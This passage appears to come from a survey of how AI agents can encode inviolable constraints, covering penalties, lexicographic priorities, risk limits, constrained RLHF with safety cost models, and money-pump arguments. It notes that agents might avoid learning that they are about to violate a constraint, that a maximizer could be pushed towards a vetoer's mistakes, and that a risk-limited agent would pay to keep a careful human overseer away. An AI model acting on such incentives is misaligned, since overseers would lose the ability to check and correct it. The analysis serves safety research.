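Barrington objects that an agent that ignores small probabilities stops caring about differences between them. If it treats one-in-a-million and one-in-ten-billion chances of killing someone as zero, it has no reason to take the safer of two cars, even when that car costs nothing extra. The agent also ignores how much harm an accident would do. Barrington imagines a car whose battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, so that a crash would launch them all. If the chance of a crash is below the threshold, the agent is indifferent between this car and an ordinary one.

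Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, limits the expected severity of violations, which is each possible violation's probability multiplied by its seriousness. Suppose a killing has a "duty value" of −10 million and the limit is −1,000. The agent first removes every option whose expected duty value is below the limit, so it won't accept more than a one-in-10,000 chance of killing one person, or a one-in-20,000 chance of killing two. This rules out the nuclear car. The agent then picks the remaining option with the highest expected value, counting possible killings along with everything else, so it prefers the safer of two acceptable cars.

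This is an expectation constraint like those in the previous section, with a penalty that also applies within the limit. An agent can get around it in the same way, by randomizing. Suppose 99 of a gun's 100 chambers are loaded, so pulling the trigger would almost certainly kill someone. The filter removes that option, however many lives it might save. But if the agent first tosses 14 coins and pulls the trigger only if they all land heads, the risk falls to about one in 16,500, which passes the filter. Barrington finds this hard to justify. Filtered Maximization also does not specify what to do when every option fails the filter.

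In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington proposes a related rule that always gives an answer. The agent calculates the expected severity of violations for each option and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some step, which can vary with the context. It then ranks the options lexicographically, first by lowest rounded severity and then by highest expected value. Suppose severity is the number of people killed and the step is 0.05. Plan A's expected killings are 0, plan B's are 0.001 and plan C's are 0.05. After rounding, A and B tie at 0 and C stays at 0.05. B has more task value than A, so the agent picks B.

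Because the agent rounds the expected severity rather than the probability, a small chance of a large disaster still counts. A 1% chance of killing one person has an expected severity of 0.01, which rounds to zero, but a 1% chance of killing a thousand people has an expected severity of 10, which rounding leaves unchanged. An agent that ignored all probabilities below 2% would treat both risks as zero.

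Rounding also gives a more sensible answer when every option is risky. Suppose one option has a 30% chance of killing someone, and another has a 30.001% chance but would cure a billion headaches. A strict lexicographic agent picks the first, and so does an agent that ignores only small probabilities, because neither of these is small. The rounding agent treats both probabilities as 30%, so it picks the second.

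A large enough benefit can justify raising the risk from 27.6% to 32.4%, because both round to 30%. But no benefit can justify raising it from 32.4% to 32.6%, which rounds to 35%. Barrington regards such cutoffs as desirable, because an agent that always let benefits justify more risk would simply be maximizing expected value. However, they also make an agent's strictness depend on where a risk falls between two multiples of 5%.

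An agent could exploit rounding by splitting one large risk into many small ones. Instead of one act that is certain to kill, it could perform 50 acts that each have a 2% chance of killing, and each risk would round to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding step smaller once the agent has taken some risk. With a step of 0.05, risks below 2.5% round to zero. After the agent takes one 2% risk, reducing the step to 0.01 would let it take only about 0.5 percentage points more.

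The step then works like an allowance for total risk, with the same difficulties that Huemer found for juries. An agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk with each action would use up 2.5 percentage points after about 25,000 actions. If the step then shrinks to zero, the agent becomes strictly lexicographic. If the designer resets the step from time to time, a patient agent can split a large risk across the resets.

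### Ronnie's Revolver

Barrington uses a case called Ronnie's Revolver to show which axiom rounding violates. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber with exactly one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. Otherwise, pulling the trigger will only scare her, and not pulling it will do nothing.

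Suppose each death has a value of −1, the scare has a value of −0.001, and 1,000 people are at risk.

| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) | Expected killings by Ronnie | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | Ronnie kills Amber | Amber is scared | 0.01 | about −0.011 |
| Don't pull | 1,000 people die | nothing happens | 0 | −10 |

With a step of 0.05, Ronnie's 0.01 expected killings round to zero. The options tie on violations, and pulling the trigger has the higher expected value, so Ronnie should pull it.

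But suppose Ronnie learns the chamber is loaded. Pulling the trigger is then certain to kill Amber, and that probability doesn't round to zero, so he shouldn't pull it. If he learns the chamber is empty, he still shouldn't pull it, because that would scare Amber for no reason. He should refrain whichever fact he learns, but he should pull the trigger if he learns neither.

This violates the sure-thing principle, the principle that if an agent should choose an option when some event happens and also when it doesn't, then it should choose that option without knowing whether the event happens. The principle is the counterpart of independence in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory.

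Neither a strict lexicographic agent nor an agent with a finite penalty violates the principle. With the same numbers, pulling the trigger has the pair (−0.01, −0.011) and not pulling it has (0, −10), so the lexicographic agent refrains whether or not it knows what is in the chamber. If the finite penalty is low enough for the other agent to pull the trigger under uncertainty, that agent would also pull it knowing that the chamber was loaded, and kill Amber to save the thousand.

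Barrington argues that Ronnie's choice makes sense for an absolutist. If Ronnie knew that the chamber was loaded, he would have a duty not to shoot, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to shoot. While he is uncertain, the risk is too small for the duty to apply, but the lives at stake still give him a reason to shoot. Barrington supports this with a variation in which the 1,000 people die if the bullet is in some other particular chamber. The probabilities are the same, and pulling the trigger now seems reasonable because it exchanges a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths for a 1% chance of one. It would be odd if the right choice depended on whether both disasters involved the same chamber.

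On the other hand, anyone who knew where the bullet was would advise Ronnie not to shoot, wherever it was. He also has a reason not to check the chamber, because if he checks, he won't shoot and his expected value is −10, while if he shoots without checking, it is about −0.011. This incentive to stay ignorant may be the more worrying consequence for an AI system, since designers would usually want a system to find out whether it is about to violate a constraint.

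Hausner's theorem shows why a tolerant rule has this problem. If an agent satisfies every axiom except perhaps continuity, either avoiding violations ranks above task value, so that any reduction in risk outweighs any gain in task value, or the two share a scale, so that a large enough gain would outweigh a violation. A rule that allows a 1% risk for a large gain but forbids a 5% risk for any gain fits neither case unless task value has an upper limit. Barrington concludes that, given plausible assumptions, an absolutist must give up either the sure-thing principle or transitivity.

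Huemer would rather give up absolute priority and use finite weights, as a penalty representation does. This removes the problem of risk, but the constraint is no longer inviolable. A designer who won't give violations a finite weight can keep independence only by being strict. For Ronnie, that means accepting ten expected deaths to avoid a 1% chance of killing one person, and for an ordinary assistant it means giving up almost all task value. Tolerating small risks keeps the agent useful but breaks independence, so the agent's choices can depend on what it has avoided finding out.

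## Training agents under each representation

Designers rarely specify a learning agent's preferences directly. In reinforcement learning, a designer who wants the agent to respect a constraint has to build it into the rewards or into the rule that uses the rewards to change the agent's behavior.

### A fixed deduction from reward

The simplest way to train an agent with a penalty representation is to subtract the penalty from its reward at each violation. This works with any ordinary learning algorithm. For the three plans, a deduction of 5,000 is enough to make A the best. But the agent has to learn the risks by trial. If it tries plan B 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that no violation occurs. It would then rate B at 12 and prefer it to A, however large the deduction. A larger deduction also makes the estimates noisier. With a deduction of a million, a single violation in 1,000 tries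 lowers B's average by 1,000.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It avoids a fixed deduction because, as with finite penalties generally, someone would have to choose the size by hand, and a large enough reward could still outweigh it.

A deduction can also be hard to learn from even when it describes the right goal. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a driver who earns reward for ending a trip in a pleasant city and loses reward for exceeding a toll budget. Until the driver learns to stay within the budget, every trip ends in a loss, so the driver may learn never to finish one.

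### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty automatically. The designer sets a limit on cost, meaning the number or severity of violations, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that matches it, which is the constraint's shadow price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes agents that keep separate estimates of future reward and future cost. Training repeats three steps:

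1. Run the current policy for a while and record its reward and cost.
2. Change the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the multiplier.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above the limit and lower it if the cost was below, but never let it fall below zero.

Suppose an agent always takes the best-scoring plan and trains under a 1% risk limit. At first λ is zero, so the agent picks C. C's risk of 5% is over the limit, so λ rises. When λ passes about 1,796, B scores higher than C and the agent switches to B. B's risk of 0.1% is under the limit, so λ falls and the agent soon goes back to C. If λ changes in small steps, the agent ends up choosing C about 18.4% of the time, because λ rises in proportion to C's excess of 4 percentage points and falls in proportion to B's shortfall of 0.9 points.

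Averaged over training, this agent meets the limit exactly. But when the designer stops training, the result is whichever plan the agent preferred at that moment, which may be plan C. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for language models. The guarantee holds for an average over training, and nobody can get a single model with that guarantee by averaging a large model's parameters.

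The relative size of the steps that raise and lower λ also matters. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raised λ by 0.01 after every episode that violated the constraint and lowered it by 0.01 after every other episode. Under this rule, λ can settle above zero only if half the episodes violate the constraint. A target of 1% violations would require upward steps 99 times as large as the downward steps. The paper reports that its agent reached the goal safely less often with this rule than with the paper's usual one.

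In practice, Lagrangian training reduces violations but does not eliminate them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes results from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Agents trained without a constraint earned high rewards but broke the safety limits. Lagrangian agents kept to the limits more consistently than agents trained with Constrained Policy Optimization. That method restricts how much each update can change the policy, which in theory keeps the agent close to its limit. Neither method guarantees that any particular run will be safe.

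Some results are much worse. *Learning When to Act* (2026) set a 1% limit on violations in three control tasks. On a simulated pendulum, the best version of the Lagrangian agent committed violations 8% of the time and the final version 43%. The spread between training runs was nearly as large as possible, which suggests that some runs were nearly always safe and others almost never. On a simulated quadrotor, the figures were 35% and 59%. On the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the best version had almost no violations, but the final version's episodes often ended early, and the average cost did not reflect this failure.

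The same paper also tested an agent with an override that replaced any action flagged by a safety check. By construction, this agent had no such violations. On the pendulum, it could wait longer between control decisions, an average of 0.385 seconds instead of 0.304. An override is a menu filter, so it is only as reliable as its safety check.

### Learning a lexicographic priority

A lexicographic agent has to learn a separate score for each priority, because adding them together would let one make up for another. Skalse and colleagues present two families of algorithms for this. In one, the agent estimates how much safety and how much task reward each action will bring in each state. Apart from occasional random exploration, it chooses as follows:

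1. Find the action with the highest estimated safety.
2. Keep every action whose estimated safety is within a tolerance τ of that one.
3. Among these, pick the action with the highest estimated task reward.

Without the tolerance, task reward would almost never matter, because learned estimates for two equally safe actions are practically never identical.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

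- There are finitely many states and actions.
- All rewards are bounded.
- Either the agent discounts every reward, or every policy eventually reaches an end state.
- The learning rate shrinks slowly enough for the agent to keep learning and fast enough for its estimates to settle. This requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state.

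The last condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference. Taken literally, it rules out exact ties, and without ties task reward would never affect the agent's choice. A designer generally can't know the smallest nonzero difference before training. For the three plans, the smallest difference in safety is 0.001, between A and B. With a tolerance of 0.0005 the agent picks A, with 0.01 it picks B, and with 0.05 it picks C.

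An agent that has to try every action must break an inviolable constraint repeatedly to learn not to. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms guarantee safety only in the policy the agent eventually reaches, not during learning. A designer could train the agent in a simulation, but Barrington points out that no simulation matches the world perfectly, so behavior that is safe in the simulation may be dangerous outside it.

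If the tolerance τ is larger than the condition allows, the agent's safety falls short of the best possible by at most τ / (1 − γ) in the long run, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points at each decision can add up to a shortfall of 10 percentage points.

The other family of algorithms, described earlier, uses the best safety score the agent can reach as its limit. These algorithms adjust the policy directly through Lagrangian training, improving safety quickly and task reward more slowly. A multiplier rises whenever safety falls more than a certain tolerance below the best score, and this tolerance shrinks toward zero during training. An agent that stops learning before the tolerance reaches zero is a constrained optimizer, because it will give up any amount of safety within that tolerance for more task reward.

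### Tests against constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic algorithms with three constrained ones, training each algorithm ten times on each of three tasks. The lexicographic agents had to minimize cost first and maximize reward second. The constrained algorithms had limits on average cost, on both cost and reward, or on the probability of a high cost.

| Task | What counts as a cost | Limit on average cost | Tolerance, as a share of the best estimated value |
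|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: raise a pole on a moving cart | Leaving a safe region | 10 | 0.1% |
| GridNav: cross a grid to reach a goal | Entering unsafe squares | 5 | 5% |
| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | 1 per collision | 1 | 5% |

The tolerances in the table apply to LDQN, the lexicographic algorithm that estimates the value of each action. On CartSafe, every algorithm except the one with a limit on probability learned to be fairly safe. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as agents with no constraint. It sometimes left the safe region, even though some policies earn high reward without ever leaving it. The other two lexicographic algorithms stayed in the safe region and earned less.

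On GridNav, LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. The other two lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward than either.

On Intersection, every algorithm crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random, but still learned to reach its destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since an agent that can't improve on its first priority moves on to the second. This is dangerous when the constraint is inviolable, because an agent that can't learn which actions are safer treats them as equally safe and pursues its task as if it had no constraint.

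### Why tolerance at each step can fail

Tercan and Prabhu study agents whose higher priorities have thresholds, beyond which improvement doesn't matter. A threshold might require a traveller to arrive within 30 minutes, while a tolerance, which they call slack, might allow a trip 20% slower than the fastest possible.

They find that earlier algorithms of this kind fail on a simple maze. The agent's first priority is to reach a goal, which earns a reward of 1, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while the detour takes four steps and crosses none. A person would take the detour, since it also reaches the goal.

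With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 at the start and the detour 0.729, so the agent needs a tolerance of at least 0.171 to take the detour. One step from the goal, finishing immediately is worth 1 and waiting a step is worth 0.9, so any tolerance of 0.1 or more also makes waiting acceptable. Waiting doesn't touch a bad tile either, so the agent can wait forever. A tolerance can allow the detour and still force the agent to finish only if the discount factor is below about 0.62.

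A fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the agent discounts rewards, only the final step is worth the full reward, so it ignores the bad tiles everywhere else and hurries to the goal. Without discounting, every action is worth the full reward because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it never has to go there. Tercan and Prabhu also cite earlier work in which the method failed when the first priority involved penalties along the way, because the agent didn't account for penalties it had already received. Many safety constraints involve such penalties.

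One of several attempted fixes is to estimate each action's value from what the agent would actually do next, rather than from what would be best for the first priority. The estimates then reflect what the agent loses by waiting forever, but they oscillate. When waiting looks acceptable, the estimates are based on the agent continuing to wait, which lowers the value of waiting until it is no longer acceptable. The estimates are then based on the agent finishing, and the value rises again.

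A more successful fix changes the policy directly. The algorithm improves performance on the most important unmet priority, but adjusts the direction of each change to avoid undoing progress on more important ones. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time, compared with 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first.

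Another fix, like some methods for constrained agents, adds the cost accumulated so far to the agent's state. If the agent finishes over budget, it receives a deduction larger than all the reward it could have collected. Ordinary algorithms can then solve the problem with their usual guarantees. Tercan and Prabhu prove that this ranks individual runs in the intended order, but when outcomes are random, the deduction works like any other finite penalty.

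They also show that a problem with several ranked thresholds reduces to a series of constrained problems. The designer looks for a policy that meets the most important threshold, then adds the next, and continues until no policy meets them all. When a learner fails to find a policy, it is hard to tell whether none exists or the learner needs more time.

### Language models with a separate safety constraint

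Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, instead trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harmfulness. It then uses Lagrangian training to maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero.

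A limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. If one answer has a cost of −3 and another a cost of 2, their average is −0.5, which meets a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". It reports that about a third of Safe RLHF's answers in each batch were still unsafe late in training. Rectified Policy Optimization counts negative costs as zero, so safe answers can't offset harmful ones, and the paper reports that only a few answers per batch remained unsafe.

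In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a final safety test. They train the model under a pessimistic version of the limit and then measure its costs on prompts held out of training. If a statistical upper bound on the average cost is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". They count this outcome as safe, although a developer might then go back to an earlier model that is no safer.

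The method was allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and returned none in 30 trials, which is just about enough to support a failure rate below 10%. In single trials at each of five increasingly strict limits, it met every limit, while Safe RLHF failed the strictest two. The stricter training didn't make answers less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time, and more harmless 46% of the time and less harmless 29% of the time.

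The guarantee covers only the average score from a learned cost model, so a model can pass the test and still give some harmful answers. Between 97% and 99% of the new models' answers were safe according to the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. If people make harmful requests more often, or rephrase them to avoid detection, the guarantee no longer holds.

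Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards range from 0 to R, a penalty of R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit, so the required penalty grows without bound as ε approaches zero. In practice they use a moderate penalty, chosen by trying several values to balance helpfulness and safety. They call harmlessness "non-negotiable", but their training objective still allows higher reward to make up for harm above the limit.

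They also changed the cost model. They found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words rather than to meaning, and even scored a refusal as unsafe because it called the request "dangerous and unethical". They trained their own cost model on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. On 1,000 prompts, it classified 898 of the new language model's answers as safe. Human experts agreed that 842 of those were safe, and found 789 of those 842 helpful. For Safe RLHF's answers, the corresponding figures were 786, 714 and 667.

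On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the new model gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, although the paper's own cost model was used to classify them. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model's win rate was 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win. These comparisons don't measure how much a constraint reduces helpfulness, because Safe RLHF has one too.

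Other methods change what the constraint covers or when it applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

### Barrington's proposals

Barrington suggests two ways to train an agent with absolute rules. One is to punish risky acts even when they turn out well. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary agent earns a reward when the patient recovers and a severe punishment when the patient dies. Barrington would punish the agent every time it prescribes the painkiller, because the risk itself is unacceptable.

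If the punishment were proportional to the risk, its average would be the same as an ordinary penalty's, and the agent would learn the same choices from less noisy rewards. Punishing only risks above a cutoff can change what the agent learns to choose. Suppose the designer punishes any act with a risk above 1%. Deducting 100 whenever the agent picks plan C lowers C's score to 0, so the agent picks B. Any deduction above 88 would be enough, whereas a penalty for actual violations has to be about 1,796, because C leads to a violation only one time in twenty. The designer still has to know the largest gain on offer, but no longer has to worry that rare violations will go unnoticed in training.

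However, training requires knowing the risk of each act. Barrington acknowledges that learning systems usually learn risks from how often events occur, so the system would have to learn the probabilities before anyone could train it to respond to them.

The other proposal divides the agent into a maximizer and a vetoer. The maximizer is an ordinary reinforcement learner, but it can act only through the vetoer, which learns to recognize unacceptably risky acts and refuses to carry them out. Barrington expects the maximizer to learn that forbidden acts are worthless, because the vetoer will always block them, and notes that other researchers have used a similar design successfully in limited settings.

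The maximizer also earns reward from any dangerous act that the vetoer wrongly allows, so training can push it towards the vetoer's mistakes. Experts found 56 unsafe answers, about 6%, among the 898 that Pandit and colleagues' learned cost model passed. A vetoer that erred this often would not make a constraint inviolable. The error rate was higher, about 9%, for answers from Safe RLHF, which had not trained against that cost model, so these errors are not evidence that the new model had learned to exploit the cost model.

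## What money pumps show about each representation

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that rational agents must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. These arguments apply very differently to penalties, lexicographic priorities and risk limits, because the three break different axioms.

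*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job candidate in 1955 who holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. An associate professorship at $5,500 seems better than that, since it carries more prestige for slightly less money. But the candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate one, again because of the prestige. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate is back with the original offer and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

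### Foresight and other assumptions

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape by reasoning backwards from the last offer, a method called backward induction. The candidate would accept the third change, so accepting the second would lead back to the full professorship at a total cost of $60. It is better to stop after the first change, having paid $20 for an assistant professorship that seems better than the original job.

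The dean can defeat this foresight by changing the order of the offers, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20 and leave the full professorship in place. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer the associate professorship, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant professorship. The candidate would accept the last offer if it came and, knowing this, would accept the second. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate professorship, so the candidate pays $20 to keep the full professorship, which refusing all three offers would have kept for free.

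Backward induction usually assumes that agents would still choose rationally, and expect to, after an irrational choice. The dean's second scheme doesn't need this assumption, because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. The candidate only has to be rational, and expect to be, at points that a rational person could reach.

Gustafsson relies on several other assumptions. The most disputed is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has already passed up. Gustafsson also assumes that an agent that prefers X to Y would pay at least some small fee to get X instead of Y. Under the Principle of Unexploitability, it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Finally, if some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation,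 Gustafsson counts them as irrational in every situation, even if that one never arises. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet an exploiter.

### Penalties: no pump, but a price

An agent with a finite penalty satisfies all four axioms, so these pumps don't work on it. With a penalty of 5,000, the risk-free plan A scores 10 and plan C, with its 5% risk, scores −150. If there is an 80% chance that someone will cancel the project before either plan starts, the scores become 2 and −30. The agent prefers A both before and after it learns whether the project will go ahead, so an exploiter has no change in preference to profit from.

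Critics sometimes object that money-pump arguments prove too much, since an infinite series of offers seems to trap even an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose an exploiter keeps offering the agent more money. Each offer looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all has to return the money and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, an agent with foresight would know that accepting the first offer leads to a loss, and would refuse it.

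Unbounded utility is a more serious exception. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that agents with unbounded utilities can be exploited by money pumps because they violate versions of independence that cover infinitely many outcomes. A penalty agent is therefore fully protected only if its utilities are bounded or its lotteries and decision problems are finite.

Immunity to money pumps guarantees that an agent's trades are consistent, but an agent with a finite penalty will still violate its constraint if the expected reward is large enough. Kosonen discusses Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Suppose the stranger instead asks the agent to violate its constraint and promises ten quadrillion units of task value. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the promise is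 true, the offer has an expected value of 10,000 units. An agent with a penalty of 5,000 units will accept, even though the violation is certain and the reward is very unlikely. This isn't a money pump, because the agent values the gamble more than what it gives up.

### The Lexi-Pessimist Pump

A lexicographic agent violates only continuity, and the case against it is weaker. In the earlier example, G is a good safe outcome worth 100, S is a modest safe outcome worth 10, and V is the violation. The agent prefers S to any gamble between G and V, however small the chance of V. It also prefers G minus a fee of one unit to S. By transitivity, it prefers G minus one unit to every gamble between G and V.

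Gustafsson's Lexi-Pessimist Pump uses this preference. The agent starts with a gamble that gives G with probability 0.999999 and V otherwise. An exploiter offers to swap the gamble for a guaranteed G for a fee of one unit, and the agent accepts. It would pay the same fee even if the chance of V were one in a trillion. The exploiter collects the fee and takes on only a tiny chance of having to supply G in place of V.

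An agent with a penalty of 5,000 would pay at most about 0.005 units to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and a millionth of that to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. The lexicographic agent's maximum fee doesn't shrink with the risk.

The lexicographic agent is also vulnerable to the reverse scheme, the Lexi-Optimist Pump. Suppose it holds plan D, which is worth 10 and has a 5% risk of violation. It will pay a fixed fee for a one-in-a-million chance of getting plan A instead, and the same fee for a one-in-a-trillion chance.

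Gustafsson calls the argument for continuity "almost a money-pump argument". In a true money pump, the agent pays to end up with exactly what it could have kept for free. Here the payment removes a one-in-a-million risk of a violation, so the Principle of Unexploitability doesn't rule out the purchase.

Gustafsson has to appeal instead to the Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which forbids paying a fixed amount when the result is arbitrarily likely to be what one would have had for free, minus the payment. Gustafsson concedes that it may be less plausible than the original principle, but still finds it compelling. It forbids more than the original, so it is easier to reject. Someone who thinks that removing a tiny risk of a terrible outcome can be worth a fixed amount has no reason to accept it.

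A footnote in *Money-Pump Arguments* shows why Gustafsson needs this principle. It describes a rule called Stochastic Leximin, which compares two lotteries by their chances of the worst outcome and prefers the lottery with the lower chance. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on. The rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and violates continuity at every level, but Gustafsson reports that no money pump can lead an agent with these preferences to a sure loss.

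An agent with a lexicographic constraint also can't be money-pumped, at least in a finite problem whose probabilities it knows. Because the agent satisfies independence, its later preferences agree with its current ones, and backward induction leads it to the plan that ranks highest at the start. Adding a pointless fee to a plan leaves the risk of violation unchanged and lowers the task value, so the plan with the fee always ranks below the same plan without it, and the agent never chooses it.

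### The charge of fanaticism

One defense of the agent in the Lexi-Pessimist Pump is that it prefers G to V by an infinite amount. Gustafsson replies that it should then be willing to pay any finite amount, not just a small one, for an arbitrarily small improvement in its chances, which "seems fanatic". That description fits an agent with a lexicographic constraint, which would give up 10,000 units as readily as one to remove the one-in-a-million risk. Anyone who could keep producing or finding such risks could drain all of its task value.

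But in another footnote, Gustafsson concedes that infinite differences in preference may justify this behavior. The argument for continuity is then compelling only if the agent's preferences contain no infinite differences, or if rationality rules such differences out. A designer who chooses a lexicographic priority intends to create an infinite difference. The pump clearly shows that designer what the agent could give up as a result, but it doesn't independently prove that the preference is irrational.

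Some agents that satisfy continuity can also be accused of fanaticism. For example, the penalty agent that gave in to the stranger accepted an almost certain loss for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Kosonen makes a similar comparison, but adds that expected-utility maximizers at least don't pay a fixed amount for arbitrarily small changes in probability.

### A pump for the risk limit

An agent with a risk limit violates independence, so it can suffer a sure loss. If it can't randomize and applies a 1% limit separately to each choice, the 80% chance of cancellation reverses its preference between A and C.

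| Plan | Before the agent knows whether the project will go ahead | Once the project is going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A | worth 2, no risk | worth 10, no risk |
| C | worth 20, 1% risk | worth 100, 5% risk |
| Choice under a 1% limit | C | A |

An exploiter can try to profit from this. The agent starts with A. Before anyone knows whether the project will go ahead, the exploiter offers to replace A with C for one unit, and the agent accepts because C is worth far more and is within the limit. If the project goes ahead, C is over the limit, so the agent pays another unit to switch back to A and has spent two units to end up with the plan it started with. If the project does not go ahead, the agent has lost one unit for nothing.

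An agent that uses backward induction avoids this scheme. It knows that it would later switch back to A, so it refuses the first trade, which would gain it nothing.

The version that survives is Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump, which builds on earlier work by the economist Peter Hammond. The agent now starts with C, and the exploiter makes two offers:

1. Before anyone knows whether the project will go ahead, the agent can pay 5 units to keep C, and the exploiter will leave it alone.
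2. If the agent refuses and the project goes ahead, the exploiter will offer to replace C with A for free.

The agent knows it would accept the second offer, because C would be over the limit by then. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A, with an expected value of 2. Paying leads to C minus 5 units, with an expected value of 15 and a risk of 1%, which the limit allows. The agent pays, and would pay up to 18 units. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept C at the same risk and been 5 units better off, whether or not the project went ahead.

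This pump requires relatively few assumptions. Paying ends the series, so the agent doesn't have to assume it would still choose rationally after a mistake. The argument also doesn't require the agent's preferences to be complete or transitive.

An agent that randomizes has the same problem if its coin toss selects C, because it then applies the limit again and rejects C. It would therefore pay, before the toss, for a device that forces it to accept the result.

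The exploiter's second offer is a free switch to a completely safe plan. A careful human overseer might make the same offer without seeking profit. The agent would pay to keep that overseer away, because it would otherwise accept the offer. This may worry a designer more than the loss of 5 units.

### Agents that ignore small risks

Kosonen finds the same weakness in agents that treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In one example, an agent would rather have nothing than take a gamble with a 49% chance of a very bad outcome and a 51% chance of a barely positive one.

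Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 1%, and its choice has only a 2% chance of mattering. If the choice doesn't matter, the agent gets the barely positive outcome. With this setup, the gamble has a 0.98% chance of leading to the very bad outcome, which the agent ignores. Choosing nothing has a 2% chance of leaving it with nothing, which is above the threshold. The agent therefore prefers the gamble, however bad the very bad outcome is and however small the benefit.

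The exploiter can then use the Independence Money Pump. The agent starts with the gamble and can pay a small fee to keep it. If it refuses and the choice turns out to matter, the exploiter offers to take the gamble away for free. The agent knows it would accept, so it pays the fee. As with the risk limit, dilution brings an unacceptable risk below a threshold, and the agent pays to avoid facing that risk directly.

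These agents also violate continuity. An agent that ignores violation risks below 1% but gives lexical priority to avoiding larger ones will pay any amount to reduce a risk from 1% to 0.9999%. Kosonen considers this payment less worrying than the Independence Money Pump, because the agent at least gets slightly better chances.

An agent that treats each choice as its last can still be exploited. It would refuse to pay in the Independence Money Pump because it wouldn't foresee the later switch, but it would fall for the simpler scheme, in which the agent with the risk limit bought C and then paid to switch back.

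Kosonen also considers rules designed to prevent exploitation, and each has its own problem. One rule forbids an agent, where possible, from making choices that lead it to pay for a plan it could keep for free. Under this rule, the agent with the risk limit refuses to pay 5 units to keep C, but it still switches to A if the project goes ahead. It avoids exploitation but accepts an expected value of 2 when it could have had 15.

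The rule also doesn't prevent overpaying. Suppose the agent starts with A and can buy C for one unit with a later chance to switch back to A, or for two units without that chance. It knows that it would switch back, so it pays two units. The rule permits this because the agent didn't own C to begin with, but it could have had C for one unit by not switching back.

A broader rule forbids the agent from paying more than it needs to for any plan. An exploiter can get around this rule by selling a slightly different version of C, such as one with a cancellation risk of 80.001% instead of 80%. This version isn't identical to the free plan, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent pays.

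### Resolute choice

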